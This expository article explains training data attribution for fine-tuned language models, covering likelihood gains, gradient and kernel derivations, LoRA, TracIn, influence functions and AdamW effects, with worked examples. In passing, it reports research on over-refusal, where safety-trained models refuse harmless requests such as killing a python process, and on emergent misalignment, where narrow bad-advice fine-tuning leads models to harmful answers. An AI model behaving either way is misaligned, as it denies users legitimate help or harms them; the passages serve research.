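# Tracing a fine-tuned model's gains on unseen inputs to its training examples, by representation similarity and likelihood

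## The question and the basic terms

Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples contributed to something a model does. With large language models, the question often comes up after fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training on a data set chosen for some purpose. Fine-tuning usually improves the model on the examples in that data set. It often improves the model on other inputs too, but those gains are harder to trace to particular training examples.

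Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general-purpose model on 5,000 short questions with their answers. The set doesn't include the question "Which river flows through Vienna?", but fine-tuning raises the probability the model gives to the answer "Danube" from 0.1 to 0.4. Which of the 5,000 pairs contributed to this increase? One candidate is a pair about the river that flows through Budapest, which is also the Danube. Another is about the capital of Austria, and a few hundred are about rivers. All 5,000 pairs also have short answers with no preamble, and that format may be most of what the model needed to learn.

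These numbers are illustrative, but the set-up is ordinary. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) starts from this set-up, with the base model Mistral-7B fine-tuned on correct question-answer pairs from the training portion of ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark. A held-out input is one that, like the Vienna question, is not in the fine-tuning data and is used to test the model.

### How a language model scores an answer

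A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model can answer questions by predicting tokens in this way. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. A good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and, once "Charles" is added to the prompt, to "Darwin".

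The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model splits "Danube" into "Dan" and "ube" and gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the answer has probability 0.1. This product gets very small for long answers, so people take its logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. The loss is the log-likelihood with the sign flipped. Each position adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, which is almost 0 for a probability near 1 and about 2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

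Training lowers this loss in small steps. Each step computes the loss on a few examples, then its gradient, a list with one entry per parameter giving how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text, and fine-tuning continues with new data. For question-answer pairs, the loss commonly covers only the answer. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), for example, defines the loss as the mean over the answer tokens given the prompt, so the update does not directly make the question more probable.

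Full fine-tuning can alter billions of parameters. Many attribution experiments, including those in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), instead use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For example, a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries has nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA of rank 32 adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 32 and the other 32 by 4,096. The product is as large as the original matrix, but training adjusts only the 262,144 numbers in the thin matrices, a sixty-fourth as many. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses this rank and computes gradients only for the added matrices, which makes the gradients much easier to handle.

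A transformer, the standard network design for language models, computes next-token probabilities from the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe it, in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, as a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. At every layer, the network draws in information from earlier tokens, processes it, and adds the result to the vector. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. After the final layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into one score per vocabulary item, and a normalising step turns the scores into next-token probabilities. Information flows only from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can contain information from the whole text. This is the usual argument for using it to represent the text, as the RepSim method does.

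Two texts represented as vectors are commonly compared by inner product or by cosine. The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The cosine divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle, and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The two measures can rank vectors differently. For example, the inner products of (3, 4) with (6, 8) and (30, 0) are 50 and 90, so (30, 0) ranks first because it is longer. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so (6, 8) ranks first because it points in the same direction as (3, 4). The same choice arises when comparing gradients, which are also vectors. *Form Over Content* notes that LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses cosines so that long answers do not dominate through the size of their gradients.

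### The gain on a held-out input

The gain on a held-out input is the rise in the log-likelihood of its correct answer from before fine-tuning to after. For a question $q$ with answer $a$,

$$\text{gain}(q) = \log p_{\text{after}}(a \mid q) - \log p_{\text{before}}(a \mid q) = \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(a \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(a \mid q)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the Vienna question, the answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92 and the gain is log 4, or 1.39 nats. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) defines gain by the same ratio but uses base-two logarithms, so the gain in this example would be 2 bits.

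Because the gain depends on a ratio, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.004 also counts as 1.39 nats, though the model would still almost never produce the answer and its accuracy would not change. This is partly a strength, since the gain measures changes in probability well before they turn a wrong answer into a right one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, give a more practical reason for using loss rather than accuracy: loss exists for every language task, and earlier work found that it correlates with the task-specific scores.

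The total gain also depends on the answer's length. If the probability of "Dan" rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and that of "ube" from 0.5 to 0.8, the two tokens contribute 0.92 and 0.47 nats, which add up to the same 1.39. A fifty-token answer has many more contributions to sum, so comparisons between answers of different lengths often use the mean per token, which is about 0.69 here.

The formula also scores only one wording of the answer. The base model may have put most of its probability on "The river that flows through Vienna is the Danube", which is just as correct. Fine-tuning on short answers would then move probability from the long wording to the short one, producing a real gain that has nothing to do with geography. The gain alone doesn't show whether the model learned the fact or only the shorter wording.

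### Three questions in one

"Which pairs helped?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

One question is what changed inside the model. Fine-tuning may have strengthened a link between cities and rivers, or it may have made every answer shorter. To find out, a researcher compares the weights or hidden states before and after fine-tuning, then undoes the suspected change. If the gain disappears, the change caused it. This doesn't identify a particular training example, because many different data sets could have produced the same internal change.

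Another reading of the question is which training examples resemble the held-out input in the model's representations. A person would probably pick the Budapest pair, but the Vienna question's hidden states may be closest to those of questions with the same grammatical form, whatever their subject. The evidence is a set of vectors and a ranking by representation similarity, and obtaining it requires no training. Such a ranking supports only limited conclusions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses cosine similarity to find the ten nearest neighbours of a hidden state in a bank of training documents, and states that the neighbours show similarity within that bank, not causal contributions from the sources.

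On the remaining reading, which is counterfactual, an example contributes to the gain if the gain would shrink or vanish without it. The direct way to test this is to train again without the example. Suppose the developer deletes the Budapest pair, fine-tunes the same base model again, and the probability of "Danube" ends at 0.25 instead of 0.4. The gain is now 0.92 nats rather than 1.39, so the counterfactual effect of the pair is 0.47 nats. A pair whose hidden state is very close to that of the Vienna question could have no such effect, because the model already predicted its answer with near certainty and had almost nothing to learn from it, while a pair on an unrelated subject could have a large effect if it taught the format.

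Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show how much a counterfactual question leaves open until someone spells it out. They write the influence of training example $k$ on a query $q$ as

$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}}) - B(q;\theta)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the actual model, $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ for those of the counterfactual one, and $B$ for the behaviour under study. Three choices go into this: the behaviour, the intervention on the example, and the training process that turns the intervention into a new model. In the Vienna case $B$ is the log-likelihood of "Danube", the intervention is deletion, and the process is fine-tuning again from the same starting point. The formula then gives −0.47, negative because deletion hurt. But the developer could also have given the pair extra weight, or rewritten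 its answer; *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares all three interventions on the same examples. Li and colleagues argue that changing any of these choices changes the question, so two methods can rank examples differently without either having made a mistake.

The formula uses an expectation because training is partly random. The order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters affect the result, so a single rerun may show mostly noise. Paulo and colleagues train twelve models for each data set they test, combining four initialisations with three orderings. Testing each of the 5,000 pairs separately in this way would take 60,000 fine-tuning runs.

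Even that would not fully answer the question. If the data contain the Budapest pair twice in slightly different words, deleting either copy alone may do nothing, while deleting both removes a good part of the gain. So the gain might vanish without a certain group of examples yet survive the loss of any one of them, and there are far too many possible groups to test. Sun and colleagues similarly point out that the usual way to score a group, adding up its members' individual scores, ignores such interactions.

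The readings give different answers in some real cases. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning had amplified a few identifiable features in the hidden states, and turning these up or down changed the behaviour. An attribution step then linked the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not produce the misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. This tests whether the documents suffice as fine-tuning data, not whether a model pretrained without them would have behaved differently.

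"Attribution" can also mean finding sources that support a model's output, as in fact-checking. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these sources from the training sources that led the model to produce the output. For example, an astronomy page can confirm a model's figure of 3,475 kilometres for the moon's diameter even if the page was not in the training data.

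### Uses, and the families of method

The most immediate use of attribution is debugging. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) observes that data sets have grown too large to curate by hand, so wrong labels and outliers get through, and that tracing a bad prediction to its sources is one way to find them. Both senses of attribution matter here because, as Worledge and colleagues point out, someone who wants to correct a false answer needs to know which of the influential examples support the falsehood.

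Tracing is also used to choose training data. LESS ranks a pool of possible training examples by how well their gradients align with those of a target set, and keeps the top 5 per cent. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the examples that helped most last time are not necessarily the ones to train on next. A model may gain little from more examples like those it has already learned from.

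The "gain" can also be a rise in the probability of unwanted answers. Paulo and colleagues study a case similar in form to the Vienna one. They fine-tune models on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, ask them 44 questions, most of them far from the training topic, and have another language model grade the replies for harm. They then score each training example for its contribution, and check the scores by removing the highest or lowest scorers and training again. Such behaviour is awkward to attribute because it is not a single string of text. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scoring examples against one test reply favours those that share its wording, so they attribute a direction in the hidden states instead.

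Attribution methods differ chiefly in where their information comes from, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) classifies them on that basis. Hidden-state similarity ranks training examples by how close their vectors are to that of the held-out input, assuming that closer examples had more influence. Gradient methods compare the parameter changes that training on each of two examples would produce, and influence functions add an estimate of the loss's curvature. Likelihood methods track how probabilities change. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026), for instance, scores each token of the training responses by how much fine-tuning raised its likelihood. Lexical overlap ignores the model and compares only wording, usually with the search formula BM25, which *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes as a baseline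 that attribution methods ought to beat. Retraining measures the counterfactual effect directly, but it takes so much compute that it is mostly used to check less demanding methods. The linear datamodeling score, for example, compares a method's predictions with the losses of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

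## How training on one example changes the likelihood of another

Each step of fine-tuning slightly raises or lowers the log-likelihood of the correct answer to a held-out input, and the gain is the sum of these changes. We therefore start with a single step, and ask which properties of the two examples determine how much a step on the Budapest pair changes the likelihood of "Danube" as the answer to the Vienna question.

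### One step on the output layer

Let $u$ be a training example and $o$ a held-out input, each with a one-token answer. Let $h$ be the final hidden state and $W$ the matrix that turns it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p$. We assume for now that training changes only $W$.

The residual $r$ is a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token, minus the model's predicted probabilities $p$. If three tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first is correct, the residual is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3). The residual is large when the model gives the correct token a low probability, and nearly zero when that probability is close to 1.

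The gradient of the loss on $u$ with respect to $W$ is $-r_u h_u^\top$. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times this gradient, so the new matrix is $W + \eta\, r_u h_u^\top$. Applied to the held-out input, it gives the logits

$$(W + \eta\, r_u h_u^\top)\,h_o = W h_o + \eta\,(h_u \cdot h_o)\, r_u .$$

The logits for $o$ therefore move in the direction of the residual of $u$, by an amount proportional to the inner product of the hidden states. Whether this helps depends on what $o$ needs. The slope of the log-likelihood of its correct token $y_o$, with respect to the logits, is its own residual $r_o$. For a small step, then,

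$$\Delta \log p(y_o \mid o) \approx \eta\,(h_u \cdot h_o)\,(r_u \cdot r_o).$$

*ResRL* (2026) proves the factorisation behind this formula for any loss that is a differentiable function of the logits.

In this example, the held-out input has the probabilities above, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and token 1 is correct. The learning rate is 0.1, and every hidden state has length one, so the inner products are also cosines.

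| Training example | $h_u \cdot h_o$ | Correct token | Probabilities | Residual | $r_u \cdot r_o$ | Effect on $o$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, −0.4, −0.3 | 0.85 | +0.051 |
| B | 0.90 | 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.5, 0.7, −0.2 | −0.69 | −0.062 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02, −0.01, −0.01 | 0.024 | +0.002 |

Ranking by hidden-state similarity would put C first, B second and A last, but only A helps noticeably. B does harm because it trains the model toward a different token in a similar context. C has the right answer, but the model already predicts it.

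The formula is accurate only for small steps. For A, recomputing the probabilities exactly gives a rise from 0.200 to 0.210, or 0.0507 nats, close to the estimate of 0.0510. With a learning rate a hundred times larger, the estimate would be 5.1 nats, which is impossible because a probability of 0.2 reaches 1 after a rise of 1.61 nats.

The product of the residuals is always positive if both examples have the same correct token. If the correct tokens differ, each example pushes down the other's correct token, and the product can be positive only if the model gives probability to the same wrong tokens on both. This happens more often than one might expect. Suppose the base model often starts its answers with "The", which has a probability of 0.8 on both the Vienna question and a question about the capital of France, with the remaining 0.2 on "Danube" and "Paris" respectively. Training on "Paris"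 pushes "The" down, and the product of the residuals is 0.64. For another question answered by "Danube", with the same probabilities, it would be 1.28. The question about France therefore has half the residual product of a question with the same answer, purely because neither answer should start with "The".

### The kernel

Training normally changes other layers as well as $W$. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a decomposition that covers all the parameters at once, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives it step by step. The derivation expands the log-probabilities to first order in the parameter change, substitutes the gradient step for that change, and applies the chain rule through the logits $z$. The result is

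$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid o) = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(o)\, \mathcal{K}(o,u)\, \mathcal{G}(u) + O(\eta^2).$$

$\mathcal{G}(u) = p_u - e_{y_u}$ is the residual with its sign flipped ($e_{y_u}$ is the one-hot vector for the correct token). $\mathcal{A}(o) = I - \mathbf{1}p_o^\top$ accounts for the fact that probabilities sum to one, so that raising every logit equally changes nothing. The middle factor is the empirical neural tangent kernel,

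$$\mathcal{K}(o,u) = \nabla_\theta z(o)\, \nabla_\theta z(u)^\top ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all trained parameters. It is a square matrix with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives how far a step that raises the logit of token $j$ on $u$ also moves the logit of token $i$ on $o$.

Anyone interested only in the correct answer can keep one row of $\mathcal{A}(o)$, which is the residual $r_o$ again:

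$$\Delta \log p(y_o \mid o) \approx \eta\; r_o^\top\, \mathcal{K}(o,u)\, r_u .$$

When training updates only $W$, the kernel is $(h_o \cdot h_u)$ times the identity matrix, which gives the earlier formula. In general, the kernel also has nonzero off-diagonal entries, so a step that raises the likelihood of "Budapest" on one question can raise the likelihood of "Vienna" on another.

The right-hand side multiplies out to $\eta$ times the inner product of the two loss gradients, which is a direct reason to use gradient similarity as a measure of influence, at least over one small step. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* that this influence is symmetric, so raising the likelihood of one example has the same marginal effect on another as the reverse. In the table above, a step on the held-out input would raise the log-likelihood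 of the correct answer to A by the same 0.051 nats.

Real answers have several tokens. Because the model predicts each answer token from the correct tokens before it, Ren can apply the decomposition to each pair of positions, one from the held-out answer and one from the training answer, and add up the results. A two-token held-out answer and a ten-token training answer give twenty terms, each with its own residuals and kernel.

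### Adding up the steps

The whole gain is the sum of the one-step changes over all steps and all the examples in them. But every term in the formula changes during training. Residuals change fastest, because training shrinks them. If the kernel changes slowly, a kernel measured once can still be useful later.

Ren's trends rest on a fairly weak version of this assumption. The kernel may change, but the relative influence of $u$ on different held-out inputs, such as its ranking of them, should stay roughly the same. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the size of the kernel was still changing well after the first 30 of 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), but which digits most affected which had largely settled. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters and shows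 that fine-tuning then behaves like learning with a neural tangent kernel. The quality of this approximation depends on the strength of the penalty.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the kernel during fine-tuning to investigate why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests such as "How to kill a python process". The researchers fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and tracked the kernel between sets of 25 harmful, 25 harmless but harmful-sounding, and 25 ordinary prompts. The kernel between the harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was large and stayed fairly stable throughout. Training on refusals therefore kept making refusals of harmful-sounding prompts more likely, and refusal rates on those prompts passed 20 per cent. This is good but narrow evidence that the kernel is stable, because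 the researchers looked only at the first token of the reply and used an approximation, as the full kernel is too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters.

The effect of a training example can change sign during training even when the kernel is stable. Ren fine-tuned models of up to about 3 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred replies and tracked other possible replies to the same prompts. Replies similar to the training reply became more likely at first, then less likely, while scrambled, ungrammatical ones became less likely from the start. Ren's explanation is that while the model is still learning the training reply, each update also raises the likelihood of similar replies. This effect fades as the residual shrinks, leaving the downward pressure that comes from probabilities having to sum to one. In the Vienna case, a long phrasing of the right answer could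 become more likely in the first epoch and less likely in the third, even if the kernel similarity between the examples stayed the same.

The size of the kernel also doesn't determine whether training on one example raises or lowers the likelihood of another. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on jigsaw puzzles with only the solutions. After 200 steps it solved 53 per cent of unseen puzzles, but its score on a test of locating objects from descriptions fell from 88.8 to 6.1. The kernel between these puzzle examples and the model's earlier tasks was much larger than for puzzle examples with written-out reasoning. When the training data was instead correct reasoning sampled from a model during reinforcement learning, the test score fell only to 84.6. The large kernel meant that training on the bare solutions changed the likelihood of the model's earlier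 answers a lot, and in this case mostly lowered it.

### Inner layers

The kernel is hard to interpret as a single matrix, but the gradient inner product splits neatly by layer. Most of a transformer's parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply an incoming vector $a$, the activation, by a weight matrix. During training, backpropagation sends a vector $\delta$ back to the layer's output, giving the direction in which that output should change to affect the loss. The gradient for one token is the outer product $\delta a^\top$. The inner product of two such gradients factorises, and summing over tokens $s$ of the training text and $t$ of the held-out text gives the layer's contribution:

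$$\eta \sum_{s}\sum_{t}\,(a_{u,s}\cdot a_{o,t})\,(\delta_{u,s}\cdot \delta_{o,t}).$$

The output layer is a special case in which $a$ is the hidden state and $\delta$ is the negative residual. In every linear layer, the influence of one text on another is activation similarity weighted by the similarity of the backpropagated gradients. Two tokens with nearly identical activations can still contribute negatively if lowering their losses requires opposite changes to the layer's output.

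If the loss covers only the answer, the output layer compares only answer positions. In the inner layers, the gradient of that loss also flows back through attention to the prompt, so the comparison includes the question's tokens. An attribution method that uses a single position misses most of these pairs of positions.

The factorisation also removes the need to write out the full gradients. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $a$ and $\delta$ have only 4,096 entries each, while one token's gradient has as many entries as the matrix. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this method, the "ghost dot-product", to get the gradient inner products of all pairs in a batch from a single backward pass. The saving shrinks for long texts because the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, as *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) notes.

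In the embedding table, which supplies the initial vector for each token, an example's gradient is non-zero only in the rows of the tokens it contains. Two examples therefore interact through this table only where they share a token, as *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) shows by deriving the gradient inner product for such layers. A full gradient comparison thus partly measures lexical overlap, weighted by how similarly the two losses would change the shared tokens' vectors.

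### The LoRA case

With LoRA, a layer's output is $W_0 a + BAa$, where $W_0$ is the frozen matrix and $B$ and $A$ are the two thin ones, up to a constant scaling factor that does not matter here. Only $A$ and $B$ have gradients, and for a pair of tokens the inner product is

$$(Aa_u \cdot Aa_o)\,(\delta_u\cdot\delta_o) \;+\; (a_u\cdot a_o)\,(B^\top\delta_u \cdot B^\top\delta_o).$$

The term before the plus sign comes from training $B$, and the term after it comes from training $A$. Each has the same form as before, except that with LoRA either the activations or the backpropagated gradients are compared after projecting them into as many dimensions as the rank, for example 32.

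Training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so that the model begins exactly as it was. With $B$ at zero, the part from training $A$ vanishes. The first step changes only $B$, and what decides its effect is

$$(Aa_u \cdot Aa_o)\,(\delta_u\cdot\delta_o).$$

A random projection to 32 dimensions only roughly preserves inner products. For vectors of length one, the typical error is about 0.2, enough to swap the order of two examples whose true similarities are 0.6 and 0.7. These distorted similarities determine the update in the run in question, so for that run the distortion isn't really an error. A run with a different random $A$ will distribute its influence somewhat differently within each layer. As $B$ grows, training $A$ also contributes, and this contribution favours directions in which $B$ has already learned to change the output.

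Many LoRA set-ups adapt only matrices inside the layers and freeze the output matrix and the embedding table. The output-layer term from the start of this derivation and the embedding term then disappear. The output-layer term is the only one that directly contains the inner product of the final hidden states. Examples with similar final hidden states may still have similar activations in earlier layers, but this needs to be checked by experiment.

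### What hidden-state similarity leaves out

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, separates the kernel into the part that hidden states determine and the rest:

$$\mathcal{K}(o,u) = (h_o\cdot h_u)\,I \;+\; W J_o J_u^\top W^\top ,$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the final hidden state with respect to all parameters below the output layer. Tomihari's subject is reinforcement learning, but the kernel is a property of the model and is the same in ordinary fine-tuning.

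Tomihari proves that if no two hidden states have a negative inner product, a step through the hidden-state part raises the trained token's log-probability more than that of any other token, whatever the context. For example, a step on "Paris" favours "Paris" on the French question, the Vienna question and a request for a poem, and the hidden states affect only how strongly. The model can favour different tokens in different contexts only through differences in similarity summed over many examples, or through the part with the derivatives.

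Those differences can be small. Between distinct samples, Tomihari measured a mean cosine of 0.606 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a standard deviation of 0.085 and a minimum of 0.247. Cosines varied much more in Qwen2.5-3B, where the mean was 0.656, the standard deviation 0.324 and the minimum 0.042. When cosines vary little, the residuals matter more. In the worked example, the hidden-state product for C was about 1.6 times that for A, but the residual product for A was 35 times that for C.

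RepSim, which compares one final-layer hidden state per text, leaves out the residuals, the derivative part, and when in training the model saw an example. It can still do well if these omitted quantities correlate with similarity, for instance if similar questions usually have the same answer and are equally hard for the model. Lu and colleagues offer some theoretical support for a link by proving an upper bound on the size of the kernel in terms of the similarity of hidden states at a chosen layer. The bound holds if the later layers are frozen or hardly change and the gradients are roughly linear in the hidden states. But it measures similarity with a weighted inner product, which may differ from both the ordinary inner product and the cosine. The bound also limits how much training on one example can change the likelihood of another when their similarity is low, but doesn't guarantee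 a large change when it is high.

### TracIn: adding up gradient products

The most direct way to turn the one-step formula into an attribution method is to sum it over training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) call this TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The ideal version trains on one example at a time and records how much each step lowers the loss on the held-out input. An example's score is the total reduction over the steps that used it, so the scores add up exactly to the gain. In the Vienna case, the 5,000 scores would sum to 1.39 nats, and some would be negative.

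Recording this would require knowing the held-out input before training, and real training uses batches of examples, whose joint effect has no obvious division among the members. The first-order approximation solves both problems, because it gives each example its own gradient product. To save compute, Garima and colleagues evaluate it only at a few saved copies of the model, or checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(u,o) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla\ell(\theta_i,u)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_i,o).$$

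Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta_i$ the parameters at checkpoint $i$. In a test on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the first-order estimate of each step's effect had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss. This supports the small-step assumption for single steps of that model, which is very different from a language model.

The choice of checkpoints matters because an example's residual shrinks as the model learns it. Suppose example C from the table began training with probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), like the held-out input. A step on C then would have raised the held-out log-likelihood by 0.093 nats, more than any example in the table. At a checkpoint saved after the model has learned C, the effect is only 0.002 nats. Consistent with this, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the last one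 did. Yet practitioners often use only the last checkpoint because using more requires more compute, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). Some versions, such as LESS, also use cosines to keep outliers with huge gradients from dominating, but a cosine discards the size of the residual, and with it part of the difference between A and C.

TracIn credits a training example with the change in loss on a test input when the model trained on that example, not with the change that removing it would cause. If a Budapest pair is duplicated, both copies get credit, even if removing either one alone would make no difference. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage over deletion. It is an advantage for someone asking what the model learned from, but not for someone deciding whether a particular pair can be removed.

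### Following an example to the end of training

Later steps can also undo or replace what an earlier one did. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define a counterfactual that includes this: leave $u$ out of one particular step $t_u$, then continue with exactly the same batches as before. To first order, the resulting rise in the final held-out loss is

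$$\eta_{t_u}\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T,o)^\top \left[\prod_{k=t_u+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_u},u).$$

$T$ is the number of steps, and $H_k$ is the Hessian at step $k$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. Each factor in the brackets is the effect of one later step, which shrinks or stretches the original change. If the learning rate times the curvature in some direction is 0.01 at each of the 200 remaining steps, the change in that direction shrinks to $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent, of its original size.

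Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing. Its influence on the final model fades more if many similar texts follow than if few do, because the model would have learned the same thing from them. A plain sum of gradient products does not capture this effect of later training.

### Influence functions

Influence functions arrive at a similar correction from the end point of training alone. The usual form is

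$$\nabla\ell(\theta,o)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta,u),$$

with all quantities taken at the final parameters and $H$ the Hessian of the whole training loss. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, describe it as simulating the removal of $u$ with one Newton step, a step that uses curvature to jump towards the new minimum. The inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat. Along a steep direction the other training examples hold the parameters in place, so removing one example moves them very little.

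The influence function is also the limit of the step-by-step formula when the curvature never changes and $u$ contributes to every step of a very long run. What remains of those contributions at the end adds up to $\eta\sum_k (I-\eta H)^k$, which equals $H^{-1}$. The sum converges only if the learning rate is small enough and the loss is convex, with positive curvature in every direction. In a direction of negative curvature, the contributions grow at every step.

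Influence functions need a strongly convex loss, training to convergence, and a result that does not depend on the order of the data. Fine-tuning a transformer for an epoch or two satisfies none of these. Because influence functions ignore order, two copies of an example get the same score even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end. Bae, Ng and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, note that the estimates agree well with retraining for linear models but often poorly for neural networks, and they trace the gap to five sources of error. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that accuracy also suffers once the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, and gets worse beyond that. Fine-tuning is far beyond that point, since even one LoRA matrix pair of rank 32 can have 262,144 parameters against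 5,000 examples.

In practice, people add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. This damping makes the Hessian invertible and limits the weight of nearly flat directions. Choe and colleagues also project the gradients into far fewer dimensions, using the factorisation into activations and backpropagated gradients. Their add-on layers look much like LoRA, with a zero matrix in the middle so that the model's outputs stay the same. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method raised throughput up to 6,500-fold over the previous best method. Sun and Valaee (2026) rewrite the influence function so that the computation depends on the number of examples rather than the number of parameters. This could suit fine-tuning, but their version works only for models that stay close to their linear approximation throughout training, and it needs a matrix whose size grows with the number of examples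 times the number of outputs. With 5,000 one-token answers and a vocabulary of 100,000, that product is 500 million.

### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the Hessian by looking only at the output layer. Suppose training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the output matrix, and reaches a point where the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero. Setting that gradient to zero and solving for $W$ shows that $W$ is a weighted sum of the training examples' hidden states. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the logits for a held-out input are then

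$$z(o) = \frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i\cdot h_o)\,r_i .$$

Like the one-step formula, this one multiplies hidden-state similarity by a residual, but it gives the finished model's logits exactly. The layers below can be of any depth and need not be convex. A training example raises a token's logit if its weight on that token is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. When an image classifier misclassified an antelope as a deer, Yeh and colleagues found that the training examples that most lowered the "antelope" logit were pictures of antelopes together with other animals, labelled as the other animal.

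The theorem requires the gradient to be exactly zero. Ordinary training rarely reaches that point, so Yeh and colleagues train the output layer further until it does. The theorem also takes the hidden states as given, so an example gets no credit for improving them, which is most of what fine-tuning inner layers can do. And the formula accounts for the logits after training, while the gain is a change from before to after. Penalizing the distance from the original output matrix would make the formula account for that matrix's change instead, but this doesn't help if the output matrix is frozen, because then it doesn't change.

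### How large the errors are

All the step-by-step formulas above assume plain gradient descent, but language models are nearly always trained with AdamW, which averages gradients over recent steps and divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradient. This can reverse a training example's effect on a held-out input. If the training example's gradient is (1, 0.01) and the held-out input's is (0.1, −1), their inner product is 0.09, so a plain gradient step on the training example lowers the held-out loss. On its first step, AdamW rescales both entries of the training gradient to about 1, so the inner product becomes −0.9 and the held-out loss goes up.

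Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters in models trained with AdamW. They measured an example's true effect by removing it from one step, rerunning the rest of training, and recording the change in loss. They then used rank correlation to compare these effects with two estimates, the product formula above with plain gradient descent and their own version of it, which follows AdamW's actual updates.

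| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
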